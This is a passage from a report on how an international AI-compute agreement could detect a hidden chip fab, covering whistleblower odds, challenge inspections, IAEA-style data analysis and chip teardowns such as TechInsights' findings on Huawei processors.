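If everyone at the fab knew it was illegal, the secret would be much more likely to leak than the nuclear programme's, but if only 100 people knew, it would be less likely to. Grimes points out that only people with adequate knowledge of a deception count towards N.

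The true figure for a fab is probably between the last two rows. A builder who has never heard of the treaty might still tell a cousin abroad that he is working on a chip factory in a certain valley. A foreign intelligence service that heard this could check whether the state had declared a fab there.

The values of p are very uncertain. Grimes could study only secrets that came out, which makes people seem more likely to talk than they are. He thinks his high estimates of how many people knew each secret more than make up for this. All three cases also come from the United States, where a whistleblower can go to a newspaper. People in a police state, with families to protect, may be far less likely to talk.

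### When everyone stays silent together

The formula treats each worker's decision as independent of the others'. But workers at the same plant hear the same cover story and fear the same police, and they may all believe that their country needs the chips.

Suppose there is an even chance that the workforce is discontented, so that each person has the FBI-based p of 2.45 in 10,000. Otherwise, everyone is loyal or frightened, and nobody talks. The chance that the fab leaks within five years is then about 50 percent, because a discontented workforce would almost certainly leak. Doubling the number of workers would make almost no difference. Putting the average p of about 1.2 in 10,000 into the formula would give 99 percent, which is far too high.

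Many people can also talk at once when something affects them all. A fatal accident or months of unpaid wages could turn a whole workforce against the project, and a change of government could remove people's reason to stay silent, as it did in Syria.

Even when someone speaks up, the information may not reach anyone who will act on it. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors about the FBI's forensic work before the scandal became public. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026), half of the whistleblowers first reported the problem inside their own organisation. A worker who reported internally at a secret fab might be in prison before the information reached anyone abroad.

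### What whistleblower schemes could add

*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that tips from employees first revealed nearly 40 percent of business fraud cases, compared with 16.5 percent for internal audits. But a company's staff can usually recognise fraud when they see it, and they may have legal protection if they report it.

At least 90 percent of the whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. A fab worker who doesn't know that the plant is undeclared lacks that understanding. Between 57 and 67 percent of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. Where the wrongdoing was ongoing and its end date was known, it typically lasted about three years, roughly the time it takes to build a fab. Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample contains only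 well-known cases in which the whistleblower succeeded, so whistleblowing may usually take longer or turn out worse.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes whistleblower protections that the nuclear treaties lack. It would protect employees, contractors and suppliers, along with their families, and cancel any confidentiality contract that stopped them from reporting a violation. Punishing a whistleblower would itself break the agreement, and member states would offer whistleblowers asylum and safe passage.

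Paying whistleblowers is a harder problem. Beri and Baker recommend giving them a share of the penalty, perhaps the 10 to 30 percent that American financial regulators pay. But a state caught with a hidden fab might never pay a fine, so the reward would need another source. Scher and colleagues warn that governments may see such rewards as paying citizens to betray their countries.

Telling workers which fabs are legal might help more. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, some of what their employer has declared. An undeclared fab would have no declaration to show them, but an agreement could publish a list of every declared fab, since most of their locations are already public. Any engineer could then check whether their workplace was on it. In the calculation, many of the staff would then count as people who know the fab is undeclared, rather than just people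 who work there. The government could still tell them that the site had a secret exemption.

A government could also stop workers from contacting anyone abroad, so Wasil and colleagues suggest regular face-to-face interviews with employees. Inspectors can't arrange interviews at a fab they don't know about, but they could ask engineers at declared fabs where their former colleagues went.

Scher and colleagues propose tracking the jobs of AI researchers and say that states could extend this to chip engineers at extra cost. About a million people work for the main AI hardware companies, so watching the companies would be cheaper than watching individuals. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC had about 20,000 employees in 2023, so a hidden fab with 3,000 staff would need the equivalent of 15 percent of SMIC's workforce. Even a few hundred experienced engineers leaving for an employer that nobody could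 identify would be a useful lead.

### What could inspectors find?

Inspectors found particles of enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran after Iran had rebuilt it. Such particles are strong evidence of enrichment because the process changes the proportions of uranium's isotopes, and hardly any other activity does.

A fab leaves no known trace that is as specific. It arranges silicon, copper, tungsten and other materials into tiny patterns, mostly without changing their isotopes. EUV machines vaporise droplets of tin to produce their light, but ordinary solder also contains tin. Traces of photoresist and etching gases might suggest chipmaking, though display factories use similar chemicals.

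A piece of a discarded wafer would be much better evidence, because an electron microscope would show the circuits on it. But the owner could remove wafers far more easily than microscopic dust.

A fab's size partly makes up for this, because nobody could quickly remove hundreds of heavy machines connected to pipes and ducts. Scher and colleagues' draft would require a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the decision to inspect. In the meantime, other countries could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. If the owner had six months, as Iran did at Kalaye, it could remove the machines, but it would still have to explain the holes left in the clean-room floor.

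Once inside, inspectors could learn a lot without any trace evidence. Wasil and colleagues note that finding an EUV machine would show what kinds of chips the plant could make. The floor area and number of lithography machines would set an upper limit on how many it could make. If the agreement required states to declare every fab, inspectors would only need to establish that the building was a fab.

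A secret production run inside a declared fab would be much harder to prove. Inspectors could examine unfinished wafers. Scher and colleagues say AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large, fast memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. Manufacturers add the memory late in production, so the circuits would be the better clue on an unfinished wafer.

Staff and records would help too. Someone with hardware manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval and leaves a paper trail. Baker recommends short-notice, randomly timed inspections with broad powers to interview people. The short notice would give managers less time to agree on a story.

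Watching the gates of a declared fab would be less useful than it was at missile factories, because wafers are much easier to hide than missiles. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, watching for missiles in every truck that left. A standard wafer box holds 25 wafers, enough for about 750 AI processors at 30 per wafer, and would fit in the back of a car.

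### Would anyone ask for an inspection?

In Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, any member could request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site in another state, but the Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus. At first the council would have only two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. This is a serious weakness because they are two of the countries most capable of building a hidden fab.

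The draft is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes against it. That makes inspections harder to block, but no state is publicly known to have requested one since the convention took effect in 1997.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states tend not to request these inspections when the suspect has a powerful ally. An accusation can damage relations, expose an intelligence source, and embarrass the accuser if the inspectors find nothing. It can also backfire, as it did in 1993, when North Korea refused the IAEA's demand for a special inspection and announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

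They propose letting unusual data trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation. A monitoring network would collect information such as power-grid data and chip export records. This would probably work better for data centres than for fabs, whose electricity use looks like that of many other factories. Scher and colleagues' draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, so inspectors would need years to check a long list of flagged buildings.

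*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests another option, international search warrants, possibly approved by an international judge whom the host country has agreed to. A country might be more willing to accept a judge in advance than an inspection once it is under suspicion. It could still refuse to let inspectors in, but it would then be defying a judge it had accepted.

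The IAEA also evaluates each state's nuclear programme about once a year, whether or not anyone has made an accusation. It compares what the state has reported with what inspectors have found and with other information, such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines whether each of 24 tools used in this process could work for AI.

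Krawec rated a database of public information the most practical of the three tools she discussed in detail. The IAEA's database gathers new material twice a day and labels it by country and facility, and analysts spend five minutes to an hour a day checking it. She rated compulsory hardware inventories much less practical because no central body exists to demand them. An agreement that required states to declare their fabs would presumably create such a body.

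Krawec wrote about AI models and computing hardware, but analysts could apply the same method to fabs by comparing a state's declared fabs with its photoresist imports, construction tenders and job advertisements. If companies were hiring lithography engineers in a city with no declared fab, that would be worth investigating.

A careful government would publish few such clues, and the IAEA's own routine procedures did not start any of the investigations that Baker studied.

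### What can a chip reveal?

Anyone who obtains a chip can work out how its maker produced it. Analysts remove the packaging, polish the chip down layer by layer and measure the transistors and wires under an electron microscope. They compare the results with chips of known origin. This method has no real counterpart in the four nuclear cases, because outsiders could not buy the uranium or plutonium.

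The best-known example is from August 2023, when Huawei began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without saying who had made its processor. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, opened one and reported within days that SMIC had made the chip with a 7-nanometre process. That process was more advanced than the United States had hoped its export controls would allow.

TechInsights had found an earlier 7-nanometre SMIC chip in 2022, inside a bitcoin-mining machine. The machine had been on sale for about a year by then, so even a product sold openly can go unexamined for that long.

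TechInsights later took apart Huawei's AI chips. In October 2024 it found a processor made by TSMC inside the Ascend 910B, although American rules barred TSMC from making such chips for Huawei. TSMC had already stopped supplying a Chinese customer whose chip appeared to match, but by then it had probably made at least two million of these processors. A year later TechInsights examined samples of the newer Ascend 910C and again found TSMC processors, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

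These teardowns showed which company had made a chip, but not which building it came from. Two fabs using the same process would produce nearly identical chips, so a hidden fab could copy a declared one. To make copying harder, inspectors could collect sample chips from every declared fab and keep a register of serial numbers. A chip that matched no declared fab, or wasn't in the register, would be strong evidence of secret production, like the particles at Kalaye that matched nothing in Iran's declared stocks. If the agreement required a monitoring device in every new AI chip, a new chip without one would also be suspicious.

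The United States and China might not trust each other's laboratories to examine chips of unknown origin. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) proposes neutral organisations to verify how chips are made, and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. The paper is mainly about tampering during design and manufacture, but a neutral laboratory could also examine chips of unknown origin.

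A teardown can't give early warning, because the fab has to be making chips before anyone can take one apart. TSMC's case shows how many chips a factory can make before anyone notices. Outsiders may also never get hold of a chip. TechInsights could study Huawei's chips because Huawei sold them, but a state that built a secret fab to supply its own secret data centres would have no reason to sell any. Outsiders would then need a worker to smuggle a chip out, or would have to find one of the data centres first. Even then, the chip would prove only that an undeclared fab existed, not where it was.
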